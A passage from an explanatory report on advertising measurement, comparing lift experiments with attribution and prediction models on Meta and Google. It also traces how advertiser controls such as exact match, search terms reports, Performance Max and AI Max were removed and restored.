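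| Type of conversion | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the median estimate from the better method was almost five times the median experimental result. Errors in individual campaigns were larger than a comparison of medians shows. With double machine learning, the typical gap between the estimate and the experiment was 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps. This study is the source of the error range that Amazon's researchers cite for models without experimental data.

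Both methods usually did better than an uncorrected comparison. Double machine learning removed at least half the bias for more than half of the outcomes. Both methods worked better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who already knew the advertiser, though the errors were large in either case.

Gordon and colleagues think the problem is missing data rather than weak models. Whether somebody sees an ad depends on who else bids in that auction and on Facebook's predictions at that moment, and Facebook doesn't keep all of this information for later analysis. Advertisers and outside measurement companies usually have even less. An optimizer that picks out likely buyers more accurately can also make the problem worse, because fewer comparable people remain among those it left out.

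The experiments had their own limits. Despite millions of participants, about 40 percent of the results for final steps were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Predicting what an experiment would find

The same researchers got much better results by comparing campaigns with one another instead of comparing people within a campaign. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) train a model on past experiments. The model learns to predict the ad effect each experiment measured, using facts the platform also has about campaigns with no control group.

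The data came from 998 pairs of test and control groups on Meta between November 2019 and March 2020. Most experiments measured several actions, such as page views and purchases, which gave the model 2,226 results to learn from. For each result, the model predicts how many conversions the ads caused per dollar spent.

It uses two kinds of information. The first is what the advertiser is and how it set up the campaign, including targeting, bidding strategy, optimization settings, experience on the platform and spending. The rest comes from the campaign's results:

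- the average number of conversions in the test group, whether or not an ad got credit for them;
- the share of people who saw the ad; and
- last-click conversions within an hour, a day, seven days and 28 days.

Last-click conversions are a biased measure of caused sales but can still help predict them. If there are usually twice as many last-click conversions as caused sales for one kind of campaign, and 1.2 times as many for another, the model can learn both corrections. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers tested it on experiments they had left out of its training.

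R² measured how accurate the predictions were. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the overall average for every campaign. Campaigns with larger budgets counted more toward the score.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions at face value | 0.19 |
| Model with advertiser and campaign facts only | 0.35 |
| Adding the test group's conversions | 0.46 |
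| Adding seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| Adding the other last-click figures and the share who saw the ad | 0.88 |

On average, last-click attribution reported a third more conversions than the ads caused. The overstatement ranged from 20 percent in e-commerce to 100 percent in travel, so applying a single discount across industries would leave large errors. In e-commerce, the raw last-click figure had an R² of 0.90 and needed little correction. In retail and travel, it was less accurate than guessing the average.

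PIE's R² dropped from 0.88 to 0.72 for advertisers with no experiments in the training data. The lower figure may also be fairer, because holding out whole advertisers keeps each campaign's results together. A random split can put a campaign's purchase results in the test data and its page-view results in the training data, which makes prediction easier.

Predictions were worse for campaigns that differed more from those in the training data. A model trained without small advertisers scored 0.30 on them, compared with 0.86 for one trained on small advertisers, though the data contained only 55 results for this group. A model trained on 2019 campaigns scored 0.60 on those from 2020, compared with 0.81 for one trained on 2020 campaigns. The 2019 data came from November and December, so holiday shopping may explain part of that drop.

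PIE also needs many experiments. Its R² was 0.37 when it learned from 50 experiments and 0.72 when it learned from 400. No ordinary advertiser has that many, so in practice the platform has to build the model. Gordon and colleagues also warn against assuming that PIE would work as well for search ads. A teapot ad may well be the reason that someone scrolling through a feed clicks and buys one, whereas people who search for a teapot before clicking already wanted one.

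### Why the decisions differ less than the numbers

Gordon and colleagues also checked how often PIE and last-click attribution would lead an advertiser to the wrong decision. They counted a campaign as a success if its caused conversions per dollar exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 50 to 150 percent of the median for similar campaigns. PIE gave a different answer from the experiment in 8 to 12 percent of campaigns, and last-click did in 12 to 20 percent. This gap between the two methods is much smaller than the one between 0.88 and 0.19.

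A small example shows how this can happen. Five campaigns have equal budgets, and the advertiser wants at least one caused conversion per $100.

| Campaign | Caused conversions per $100 | Last-click conversions per $100 | Does last-click give the right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, stop |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes, stop |
| C | 0.9 | 1.2 | No, it should stop |
| D | 1.5 | 2.0 | Yes, continue |
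| E | 3.0 | 4.9 | Yes, continue |

Last-click has an R² of 0.19 here too, but it gives the wrong decision for only one campaign in five. Campaign E accounts for about nine-tenths of the squared error, but the decision for E doesn't change because it is far above the threshold by either measure. The wrong decision is for campaign C, where a much smaller error puts the campaign on the wrong side of the threshold.

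Something similar probably happened in Meta's data. Last-click ranked the campaigns in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.89), so its inflated numbers mattered mainly for campaigns close to the threshold. Large errors on a few expensive campaigns can also lower R² sharply, because R² squares errors and weights them by spending, whereas the decision test counted each campaign once. Because experiments also have random errors, even a perfect prediction for a campaign near the threshold would sometimes fall on the opposite side from the experimental result.

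Last-click seldom led to rejecting a good campaign but often led to approving a bad one, while PIE led to both mistakes about equally often. An advertiser that relies on last-click will therefore tend to keep too many campaigns.

An owner who is only deciding whether to keep a campaign can often manage with last-click numbers. The optimizer needs more accurate ones because it uses them to set bids. If it bid in proportion to last-click conversions, it would overbid by about 63 percent on E's clicks and 33 percent on D's, and so shift money from D to E for no good reason.

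### Bidding for estimated caused sales

Meta now offers advertisers a setting called incremental attribution, which makes the optimizer bid for conversions that Meta's model predicts the ads will cause, instead of every conversion that an attribution rule would credit. According to Gordon and colleagues, Meta developed its model independently but used an approach similar to PIE, drawing on a large set of past experiments.

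Accurate estimates would fix the main problem for the tea-set seller from the last section. The optimizer would move the money from regular customers to new people, who cost half as much per caused sale.

But the model has to be accurate for different people within a campaign, and PIE's results don't show that it can be, because PIE predicts the total for a whole campaign. A model that applied the same discount to both of the tea-set seller's groups could get the total exactly right, and the optimizer would still spend the money on regular customers.

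Optimization can also turn harmless errors into expensive ones. Suppose ten audiences all cost $40 per caused sale, and the model's estimates range from $30 to $50 but average $40. The optimizer puts the whole budget into the audience with the $30 estimate, so the advertiser pays $10 more per caused sale than the model estimated.

PIE also assumes that the relation between a campaign's measurements and its caused sales stays the same. If many advertisers switch to the new goal, the optimizer will show ads to different people, and a correction learned from older campaigns may no longer be accurate. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms keep adding recent experiments to the training data, and suggest that they could run small tests continuously without involving advertisers.

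An advertiser can check the new setting with its own lift test. It can split its audience in two, bid for credited conversions in one half and estimated caused conversions in the other, and give each half a control group. Facebook already supports tests with several pairs of test and control groups, and 75 of the 563 experiments in the 2022 study had more than one pair. But the advertiser would need to measure the difference between two effects that are each hard to measure alone. For the typical retailer in the Yahoo data, this design would need about 1.4 million people in each of the four groups, even if one setting added 35 cents per person and the other added nothing.

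## Comparisons run by the platforms

The shop's owner needs a lift test of both an automated campaign and one set up by hand to learn whether the automated one causes more sales per dollar. Google and Meta could run that comparison more easily than anyone else, but they measure most of the gains they advertise by counting credited conversions.

### The gains that Google and Meta report

The two Google figures below come from the court record in the government's antitrust case and from Google's May 2025 announcement of AI Max. PPC Land reports the three Meta figures.

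| Feature | Claimed gain | Basis | Conversions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-time bidding | 15 to 30% higher return | Court record | Credited |
| AI Max | 14% more conversions at a similar cost | Google's announcement | Credited |
| Advantage+ shopping campaigns | 12% lower cost per purchase | 15 A/B tests by Meta | Credited |
| Automatic placements | 11.7% lower cost per action | Meta's own average | Probably credited |
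| No detailed targeting exclusions | 22% better performance | Meta's statement | Not specified |

Google promised a larger gain from AI Max, 27 percent, for campaigns that still relied mostly on exact and phrase match. Both AI Max figures are based on conversions credited to ads in Google's ordinary reports.

The 12 percent figure has the clearest basis. In an A/B test, Meta randomly divides people between two campaigns and compares the results, without a control group that sees neither. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tests count only conversions Meta can link to an ad. The tests can show which campaign gets more credit per dollar, but not which one causes more sales.

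This matters more because attribution can exaggerate the two campaigns by different amounts. Automation changes who sees the ads, and the tea-set seller's optimizer cut the cost per credited sale by showing ads to more people who were going to buy anyway. Suppose the ads cause 50 percent of the credited purchases in a manual campaign and 44 percent in an automated one. That small difference would cancel a 12 percent saving per credited sale.

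Meta sometimes publishes incremental figures too, and they can appear alongside figures that aren't. In one set of slides, Meta credits Advantage+ shopping campaigns with a 32 percent higher return on ad spend, based on 31 advertisers in 2022, and its automated creative features with 14 percent more incremental purchases per dollar. The two figures aren't comparable because only the second is incremental.

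Other comparisons aren't randomized. PPC Land's *Meta's AI advertising gamble* cites research by Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, in which Advantage+ shopping campaigns returned $4.52 per dollar, 22 percent more than the American average of $3.71. Retailers with many regular customers would tend to report high returns from any campaign, so the gap may come from which retailers use Advantage+.

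### Haus's tests of Advantage+

The best outside evidence comes from Haus, a company that sells incrementality tests. *The Meta Report* (2025) draws on 640 tests of Meta ads that Haus's customers had run since the start of 2024, including some that directly compared Advantage+ with manual campaigns. Haus mainly used regional tests, as eBay did, according to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)*.

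Meta's own reports showed a 2.4 percent higher return for Advantage+ than for manual campaigns among these customers. In the experiments, however, Advantage+ brought in an average of 12 percent less incremental revenue per dollar spent than manual campaigns, counting sales on the brands' own sites, and the manual campaign did better for 58 percent of brands.

The 12 percent gap probably understates the difference, because the Advantage+ campaigns spent 18 percent less per day. A smaller budget should normally earn a higher average return, since campaigns buy the cheapest sales first. If sales grow with the square root of spending, the smaller of two equally good campaigns with those budgets would earn a return about 10 percent higher.

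The length of the test also affected which type of campaign won. The average test ran for just under 19 days, and Haus then counted sales for about nine more. Advantage+ was 9 percent ahead of manual campaigns at the midpoint, level when the test ended and behind once the later sales were included. Those later sales raised the measured return by 32 percent for manual campaigns and 17 percent for Advantage+.

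Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested to AdExchanger's audience that Meta's software may be so good at finding buyers that it targets people who are already going to buy. Haus's figures rule out the simplest version of this, that Advantage+ only targets existing customers. New customers made up 70 percent of its effect, compared with 65 percent for manual campaigns, and about 15 percent of the spending in both went to people who had already dealt with the brand. If Kory is right, the wasted money goes to people who are new to the brand but had already decided to buy.

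Haus doesn't say how many brands ran the direct comparison, and with fewer than about 150, a 58–42 split is hard to distinguish from chance. The average advertiser in the data spends $14 million a year on Meta, so the result may not apply to a small business. Gordon and colleagues also warn that advertisers who run experiments probably differ from those who don't. Haus has a commercial interest in showing that platform reports can mislead, whichever type of campaign wins.

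The finding may also be out of date. Kory said that later changes to Andromeda, the system that narrows down Meta's candidate ads, could have made Advantage+ much better.

More than a dozen brands that had put over 75 percent of their budget into one of the two types tried a roughly even split, and their incremental return fell by 18 percent on average. This fits the earlier argument for merging campaigns.

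### Giving the optimizer a better count

Haus has also tested incremental attribution, a setting that makes Meta's optimizer bid for sales its model predicts the ads will cause. In 2025 the setting beat standard attribution in only 43 percent of the tests. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution* (2026) reports that the result has since reversed.

For each brand, Haus measured the incremental return under both settings and divided the new setting's return by the other's, so a ratio above 1 favors the new setting. The typical ratio was 0.80 in the year to June 2025 and 1.26 in the following year. That 26 percent gain, measured in sales the ads caused, is larger than any of Meta's in the table above.

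The reversal is less certain than it appears from the two ratios. Haus gives 80 percent ranges of 0.58 to 1.10 for the first year and 1.11 to 1.43 for the second. The first range includes 1, so the early tests did not clearly show that the setting was worse. The usual 95 percent range for the second year would be roughly 1.04 to 1.53, which still favors the setting, though its lower end is close to 1.

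The mix of brands also changed, with brands that sell only through their own sites making up more of the tests in the second year than before. The ratio that year was 1.38 for those brands and 1.02 for brands that also sell elsewhere. Some of the tests ran both settings at the same time with equal budgets, while others compared the new setting with separate tests by the same brand.

Still, the second-year result suggests that the problems with automated campaigns came partly from the metrics advertisers chose. Meta's software did better for these brands when its bids targeted a closer estimate of what they wanted.

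### The test with a 17 percent result

A guide to Advantage+ from the trade publication PPC Land reports a much more damaging result, from an incrementality test in which the ads caused only 17 percent of the conversions that Meta credited to them. The guide cites PPC Land's own earlier article, *Meta's AI advertising gamble*, which gives the result in one sentence and doesn't name the tester, the advertiser or the method.

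The test has no known author, so nobody can check it, and one advertiser's result is weak evidence about other advertisers. The number could still be right, since only 23 to 36 percent of the credited users in TikTok's study were incremental.

Other figures are much more favorable to Meta. *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution Setting on $1M in Ad Spend* describes a trial by the agency Seer Interactive in which Meta's model classed 13 percent of conversions as non-incremental. The ads supposedly caused the other 87 percent, but that figure is Meta's own estimate, not a result from a control group.

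Haus found that Meta's reports fall 15 percent short of the sales its ads cause when advertisers use a common rule that counts only purchases on their own sites within seven days of a click. Some of the shortfall comes from people who see an ad and buy without clicking it.

Meta (2026) goes further, saying that attribution models without experimental data credit other channels with 31 percent of the conversions its ads cause. PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* traces the figure to 307 studies over nearly three years. Meta gains if advertisers believe the claim, because they would move money to Meta from channels such as search. But the claim is plausible because, as Konitzer explained, the last company to reach a buyer often gets credit for a sale that another company's ad caused.

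No single adjustment converts the number of conversions Meta reports into the number its ads caused. The right adjustment depends on the attribution rule and the advertiser, so Haus tells each brand to run its own test, even though it has averages of its own.

### When each ad gets its own audience

An advertiser that runs its own A/B test to learn which of two ads is better faces a different problem. Suppose the teapot shop tests a picture of a family at tea against an ad for a discount. Meta randomly decides which ad each person is eligible to see, but within each half it shows the ad to the people its software predicts will respond to it. The family ad and the discount ad therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

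It can reverse the result:

| | Tea enthusiasts | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the family ad | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Purchases | 40 (5%) | 2 (1%) | 42 (4.2%) |
| People who saw the discount ad | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Purchases | 12 (6%) | 16 (2%) | 28 (2.8%) |

The discount ad works better than the family ad on both tea enthusiasts and everyone else, but the family ad wins the test because Meta showed it mostly to enthusiasts. The owner can't discover this because Meta doesn't report results separately for enthusiasts.

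If the shop will run the winning ad on Facebook, and Facebook will keep delivering it to the same kinds of people, the family ad is a reasonable choice. But the discount ad would sell more teapots on a poster in the shop window, where nobody selects the audience.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented divergent delivery in a test they ran for the City of Detroit in 2018. The city wanted to know which messages would attract job applicants, partly to use them on flyers and at job fairs. The researchers tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of City Hall. Over three weeks, 96,150 people saw the ads.

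Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, 49.7 percent for data analysts and 47.4 percent for patrol officers. The audiences for the two charity ads used as controls also differed, with women making up 57.0 percent for the ad against truancy and 50.8 percent for the ad for a police sports league.

These gaps are modest, and Braun and Schwartz could have corrected for gender if it had been the only difference. But Facebook's software chooses people using far more information than it reports, so the researchers couldn't tell how else the audiences differed. They conclude that even a test whose audiences match in age and gender might not compare the ads fairly.

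They also show that control groups don't solve this problem. The Detroit test had a control group for each ad, so it could in principle measure how many applications each ad caused among the people Facebook chose for it. But if the patrol ad had a larger effect than the analyst ad, that could still be because Facebook showed the patrol ad to more persuadable people.

### Meta's researchers respond

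Burtch and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Meta's records from spring 2025. Three of the five researchers are Meta employees who own its stock, and a fourth works there part-time. They had access to data that outsiders don't have, including 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize each person when it ranks ads.

For every test, they compared the two groups on these 72 numbers and 14 ordinary facts such as age, gender and number of friends. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. For gender, that is a gap of about 10 percentage points, so none of the gaps between Detroit's job ads would have counted.

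| Tests | Meaningful differences | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3,204 lift tests | 0.16% | 5% |
| 181,890 A/B tests | 22% | 25% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at conversions | 14.4% | 32% |
| 612 A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at awareness | 5.07% | 18% |
| 3 A/B tests with the strictest settings | 0% | About 5% |

Chance alone would make about 5 percent of the differences between groups statistically significant. The lift tests are consistent with that but the A/B tests aren't, although many of the A/B tests compared campaigns meant to reach different people. Only 46,912 of them, about a quarter, used the same goal, audience, budget and bids on both sides. Even in those, the groups differed more when the optimizer was set to find buyers than when it was set to reach as many people as possible.

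The researchers recommend settings that leave the optimizer little to decide. They advise advertisers to aim for reach, choose the placements by hand, keep everything except the ad identical, and show each person the ad about once. Very few advertisers do this. The researchers found three such tests in their main sample and 17 more by searching two further years, and one of the researchers ran another with five ads and 1.8 million impressions. None of these tests showed clear evidence of imbalance, though in the group of 17, about 3 percent of the differences in Meta's 72 numbers were still meaningful.

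Outsiders can check a test's groups for balance only on age and gender. Burtch and colleagues suggest treating a test with suspicion if the t-statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to chance variation, exceeds 1.5 for either. They add that passing this check doesn't guarantee balance on other characteristics.

Some researchers have followed the advice. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under social media posts affect readers, optimized its ads for reach to keep the audiences similar. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) reports Braun and Schwartz's more modest request that people who use ordinary A/B tests stop presenting them as balanced experiments.

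The recommended settings have a drawback for advertisers. A test optimized for reach shows which ad works better on a broad audience, but the advertiser will probably run the winner in a campaign optimized for purchases, where the other ad might sell more. Burtch and colleagues therefore defend divergent delivery as a deliberate feature that lets advertisers see how each campaign would perform in normal use. That defense is reasonable with regard to the audience, but the tests still measure performance by credited conversions.

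Advertisers can also compare Advantage+ fairly with a manual campaign despite divergent delivery, as long as they run a lift test of each campaign. Selecting the audience is part of what Advantage+ does, so a fair test should include it.

### Google's experiment tools

In August 2026, Google expanded the tests that advertisers can run on Search campaigns. *Performance Planner gains one-click apply to live Google Ads campaigns* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test that Google planned to release in September, which compares different budgets and return targets across several campaigns at once. Advertisers can now also test AI Max without first removing their brand and location settings.

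An AI Max experiment splits the traffic and budget of one existing campaign, running part of it with AI Max off and the rest with it on. Google says this gives faster results than its older method, which copied the whole campaign and needed time for the copy to learn. The advertiser can let Google apply AI Max automatically if the results are favorable.

Both parts show ads, so the experiment has the same weakness as Meta's A/B tests. Suppose AI Max starts matching the teapot shop's ads to searches by people who would have found its free listing anyway. The AI Max side would gain credited conversions and might win, even though the shop sold no extra teapots. Keeping the brand settings on helps because the owner can use them to exclude searches for the shop's name from the test.

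Rijo lists six conditions that prevent a campaign from using the new test, including a shared budget and a bidding strategy that covers several campaigns. Another is that Google's automatic ad text is switched on, which also rules out the older method. Google was about to move campaigns with that feature, among others, to AI Max in September, so their owners would have had to turn the feature off before they could test the change.

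Google does offer a test with a real control group, Conversion Lift, which works much like Facebook's. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement* lists Search and Performance Max among the campaigns the test covers. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* warns advertisers not to confuse the incremental conversions the test measures with the attributed conversions in their ordinary reports.

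Google sets a low standard for evidence. Its *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* tells advertisers they can treat results with 50 to 90 percent certainty as "directional". If certainty means the estimated chance that the ads caused any extra sales, a campaign with no effect would land in that range about 40 percent of the time. An owner who increases spending because of a 60 percent result is doing little better than guessing.

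### Errors, allegations and audits

Even a well-designed test depends on the platform counting correctly. The bug that Facebook disclosed in 2020 affected some of its lift tests from August 2019 to August 2020. Facebook said it had fixed it, but by then advertisers had used the faulty results to set budgets. The experiments that Gordon and colleagues analyzed ran during the same months, but the researchers used records of individual users instead of the summaries sent to advertisers, so the bug may not have affected their results.

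In August 2025, Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, filed a whistleblower complaint with an employment tribunal. Purkayastha alleged that Meta had counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue from Shops ads, which lead to stores inside Facebook and Instagram. This allegedly inflated the return on those ads by 17 to 19 percent. Meta rejected the allegation and contested the case. PPC Land says the matter has not been publicly resolved.

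If the complaint is right, a reported return of 4.8 would actually be about 4.1. An advertiser that knew this could correct for it. Comparing Shops ads with other ads whose returns leave out shipping and tax would do more harm, because the advertiser would move money to Shops ads that had sold no more than the others. A control group wouldn't reveal the error if the platform inflated the value of each sale in the same way in both groups. The advertiser could find it by comparing Meta's revenue figure with its own books.

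The Media Rating Council, an American industry body, audits and accredits the methods companies use to count ad impressions and filter out fake traffic. An accredited count gives the teapot shop some assurance that its ads ran, but not that they caused anyone to buy.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives advertisers a broader right. Since March 2024, it has required large platforms, including Google and Meta, to give advertisers free access on request to the platforms' measuring tools and to the data needed for independent verification. This includes data that the platform hasn't combined into totals, and advertisers can authorize an outside company to examine it. The European Commission opened its first investigations under the Act the same month. They concerned app stores, search rankings, browser choice and Meta's paid ad-free subscriptions, not ad measurement.

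If the data were detailed enough, an outside auditor could check the purchase counts for a lift test's two groups and catch an error like Facebook's. But the Act doesn't require a platform to withhold ads from a control group. Without one, an advertiser could use the data to check that Meta had applied its attribution rule correctly, but still wouldn't know how many of the credited sales the ads had caused.

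## Reports and controls removed and restored

A lift test can show the teapot shop's owner that a campaign causes too few sales, but it can't fix the campaign. To do that, the owner needs tools for steering the optimizer or stopping it. Since 2012 Google and Meta have repeatedly withdrawn such tools, replaced them or given them back. The tools do four different jobs:

- Limits are rules that the owner sets in advance, such as a negative keyword or a minimum age.
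- Records, such as the search terms report, let the owner look up what the optimizer did.
- Corrections undo one particular result. The owner might delete a headline that Google wrote.
- Refusal keeps a decision away from the optimizer altogether, for example by turning off Google's wider search matching.

| Date | Product | Change | Kind of tool | For the advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google Search | Exact and phrase keywords begin to match close variants | Limit | Looser |
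| 2014 | Google Search | Google ends the opt-out from close variants | Refusal | Lost |
| 2018 | Google Search | Exact match extends to searches with the same meaning | Limit | Looser |
| 2019 | Smart Shopping | Google promotes a campaign type with few controls or reports | Limits, records | Lost on joining |
| 2020 | Google Search | Google leaves rarer searches out of the search terms report | Record | Reduced |
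| Feb 2023 | Performance Max | Account-level negative keywords arrive, and Google promises brand exclusions | Limits | Gained |
| Jan 2025 | Performance Max | Campaign-level negative keywords for everyone | Limit | Gained |
| Jan 2025 | Meta | Meta removes detailed targeting exclusions | Limit | Lost |
| Apr 2025 | Performance Max | Google announces search terms, channel and fuller asset reports | Records | Gained |
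| Aug 2025 | Performance Max | Device and age limits, and removal of more generated text | Limits, correction | Gained |
| Oct 2025 | Meta | Up to 5 percent of spending can reach each excluded placement | Limit | Looser |
| Early 2026 | AI Max | Google opens text guidelines to all advertisers | Limit | Gained |
| Sept 2026 | Google Search | Google moves two older features into AI Max | Refusal | Narrower |
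| From Aug 2026 | Meta | Bid reductions begin to replace placement exclusions | Limit | Lost in most sales-related campaigns |

Most of the gains went to Performance Max, which had started with the fewest tools.

### How exact match stopped being exact

When Google began matching exact keywords with close variants in 2012, it let advertisers opt out. In its August 2024 ruling in the government's antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that about 25 percent of advertisers, measured by revenue, had opted out before Google removed that option in 2014.

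Twenty-five percent is a large share for a setting that advertisers had to change themselves, though it doesn't show that they were right to want strict matching. The other 75 percent included advertisers who liked the looser matching and advertisers who never noticed it, so the figure probably understates how many would have chosen strict matching if Google had asked them.

Google argued that looser matching saves work. A shop owner who wants to cover "cast iron teapot", "cast-iron", "tea pot" and the plurals needs eight keywords, not counting misspellings. With 500 products, that comes to 4,000. An owner who forgot one would lose those sales without finding out, because the search terms report lists only searches on which the shop's ads ran.

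This is a good reason to make looser matching the default, but not to abolish the opt-out, since the advertisers who had opted out were willing to do the work.

In 2017 Google let exact match ignore word order and small words such as "for", and the following year it added searches with the same meaning as the keyword. Google's software decides which searches qualify, and it might treat "cast iron kettle" as equivalent to "cast iron teapot", though many cast iron teapots have an enamel lining and shouldn't be heated on a stove. A shop owner who disagrees can't go back to the old exact match and has to add "kettle" as a negative keyword. Owners used to list the searches they wanted, and now they also have to keep a much longer list of the ones they don't want.

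### Searches the owner pays for but can't see

To write that list, the owner has to know what people are typing. In 2020 Google limited the search terms report to searches that a significant number of people had made. The court found that the share of searches JPMorgan couldn't see rose from about 5 percent to about 20 percent.

Suppose the teapot shop spends $1,000 a month on search ads, and $100 of that goes to irrelevant searches. If the report leaves out 5 percent of the spending, the owner can find and block $95 of the waste, and $5 stays hidden. If it leaves out 20 percent, $20 stays hidden. The hidden waste recurs every month because the owner never learns which words to block.

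If a quarter of the money spent on hidden searches is wasted, that is $50 a month the owner can't save. The real loss may be larger, since software probably matches rare searches worst. The owner can still count the hidden clicks by subtracting the listed clicks from the billed clicks, but that doesn't show which searches to exclude.

Google's *What's new in Performance Max campaigns* (2023) contrasts negative keywords with a newer tool that also catches misspellings. So in 2023 an ordinary keyword could match a misspelled search that the same term, used as a negative keyword, didn't block.

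Google said it cut the report to protect privacy. A search that combines a person's name with an illness could identify that person to every advertiser whose ad they click, and hiding rare searches reduces that risk. But Google could have protected the same people by letting advertisers decline to appear on any search it wouldn't disclose. Some advertisers would have kept buying hidden searches because they lead to sales, and others, perhaps a bank with strict rules, would have given them up. Google would have lost some paid clicks.

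### What Performance Max gave back

Smart Shopping, the forerunner of Performance Max, had neither a search terms report nor negative keywords, so retailers that switched from an ordinary Shopping campaign lost both. Performance Max also launched without them. According to AdExchanger, its advertisers also couldn't see how much Google had spent on each channel, which formats it had used or which videos had done well. Outside vendors pieced together part of this information for some advertisers.

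Advertisers' first objection was to ads on searches for their own names. In February 2023, Google said brand exclusions were coming soon and offered account-wide negative keywords.

An account-level negative keyword can't block a search in one campaign and allow it in another. Suppose the shop runs a Search campaign for spare lids, which does well on "teapot repair", and a Performance Max campaign for new teapots, which wastes money on it. If the owner blocks "repair" for the account, both campaigns lose the search. Ordinary Search campaigns already offered campaign-level negative keywords when Performance Max launched, but Performance Max didn't get them until a beta in 2024. In *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features*, Google product director Akabas (2025) announced them for all advertisers, more than three years after the launch.

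Brand exclusions are in some ways better than the negative keywords they supplement. They cover clear misspellings and foreign scripts, and they don't block searches that use the brand's name for something else. Google gives the example that excluding the browser Chrome won't block "chrome exhaust tips". But the advertiser has to pick from Google's list of brands or ask Google to add one, and Google's software then judges what each search refers to. That is easy for a famous name, but a shop called The Teapot couldn't be sure the software would tell searches for the shop from searches for teapots.

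In 2025 retailers also got the option to exclude their brand from text ads while keeping it for Shopping ads, which show product pictures. This does give finer control, as Akabas said, but Shopping ads can still get credit for sales to regular customers who typed in the shop's name. Those cheap sales lower the campaign's average cost per sale, which hides the expensive ones.

In *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max*, Akabas (2025) promised results by channel, a full search terms report, and clicks and costs for each headline, image and video. The "full" search terms report would only match the one for Search campaigns, in which Google had reduced the detail in 2020.

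### Reports with no matching control

A report is much more useful if the owner can act on it. An owner who finds "teapot dome scandal" in the search terms report can block that term, and one who finds a bad headline in the asset report can remove it. Since August 2025, owners have also been able to remove text that Google wrote for a landing page it chose itself, according to Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025).

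The channel report came with no such control. If it shows that $20 of the shop's daily $50 went to YouTube and led to no sales, Google's software still decides how to divide the budget between channels. The owner can change the videos, lower the total budget, or leave Performance Max and buy each channel in a separate campaign.

Akabas suggests that a home and garden retailer could add more videos if the report shows YouTube doing well. If poorly matched landing pages are holding back its Search ads, the retailer could let Google choose the pages. Both suggestions give the optimizer more options, and the second also gives it another decision to make.

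Google makes a serious argument against judging channels by these figures, which show average returns rather than what the next dollar would return. Suppose a shop spends $30 on Search and gets back $180, and spends $20 on YouTube and gets back $60. Search returned $6 per dollar and YouTube $3. But the shop may already have bought the best searches, so another $5 there might return only $10. If the last $5 spent on YouTube also returned $10, moving it to Search would gain nothing. A good optimizer spends until the last dollar returns the same in every channel, even if the average returns are far apart.

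All of that is correct, but the owner can't tell from the report whether the optimizer has done it. The report would show the same averages if the last $5 on YouTube had returned nothing. Google told AdExchanger that it had held back detailed figures partly because advertisers might misread them. It could have helped by reporting an estimate of what the last dollar in each channel returned, which is the number it advises advertisers to care about.

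The negative keywords also apply only to Search and Shopping ads, so adding "cheap" to a list won't keep an ad for a luxury teapot off a YouTube video about cheap kitchenware. Device and age settings are firmer controls. Google gives the example of a games company that wants to advertise only on devices that can run its game.

In late 2026, an owner who reads all these reports still doesn't see the rarest searches, the predicted chance of a sale used to set a bid, or the return on the last dollar spent in each channel. The reports also count sales credited to a channel, so a channel that causes no sales can look excellent.

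### AI Max and the September 2026 migration

AI Max came with more controls and reports than Performance Max had at launch, probably because it runs inside Search campaigns, whose owners were used to them. An owner can name brands to appear with or avoid, exclude web pages from use as landing pages, and delete generated text. The search terms report marks the searches that AI Max found and can list each one beside the headline and page the person saw. According to a Google help page, this view covers the whole path from search to landing page, which the older report did not.

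The text guidelines include a list of 25 banned terms, which software can check letter by letter, and instructions such as "don't imply our products are cheap", whose effect depends on how a language model interprets them. The model might avoid "cheap" and write "easy on the wallet" instead. The owner can delete that headline if they notice it, but some people will already have seen it.

Google's September migration put many advertisers into AI Max whether or not they had asked for it. The settings they received depended on which older feature they had been using:

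| AI Max feature | Campaigns set to broad match | Campaigns with automatic ad text | Dynamic Search Ads (February 2027) | Where owners can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search matching | On | On | On | In each ad group |
| Generated text | Off | On | On | For the campaign |
| Choice of landing page | Off | Off | On | For the campaign |

The migration is awkward for advertisers who used automatic ad text. PPC Land's *Google blocks new broad match settings before September 1 AI Max migration* (2026) points out that they had agreed to generated headlines but not to wider search matching. They can restore the arrangement they had in August only by turning off search matching in every ad group, which means changing 40 settings for a shop with 40 ad groups.

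PPC Land's *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto upgrade* (2026) reports that advertisers could avoid the automatic upgrade by switching off the older feature first. They could choose more or less automation than before, but couldn't keep their existing setup.

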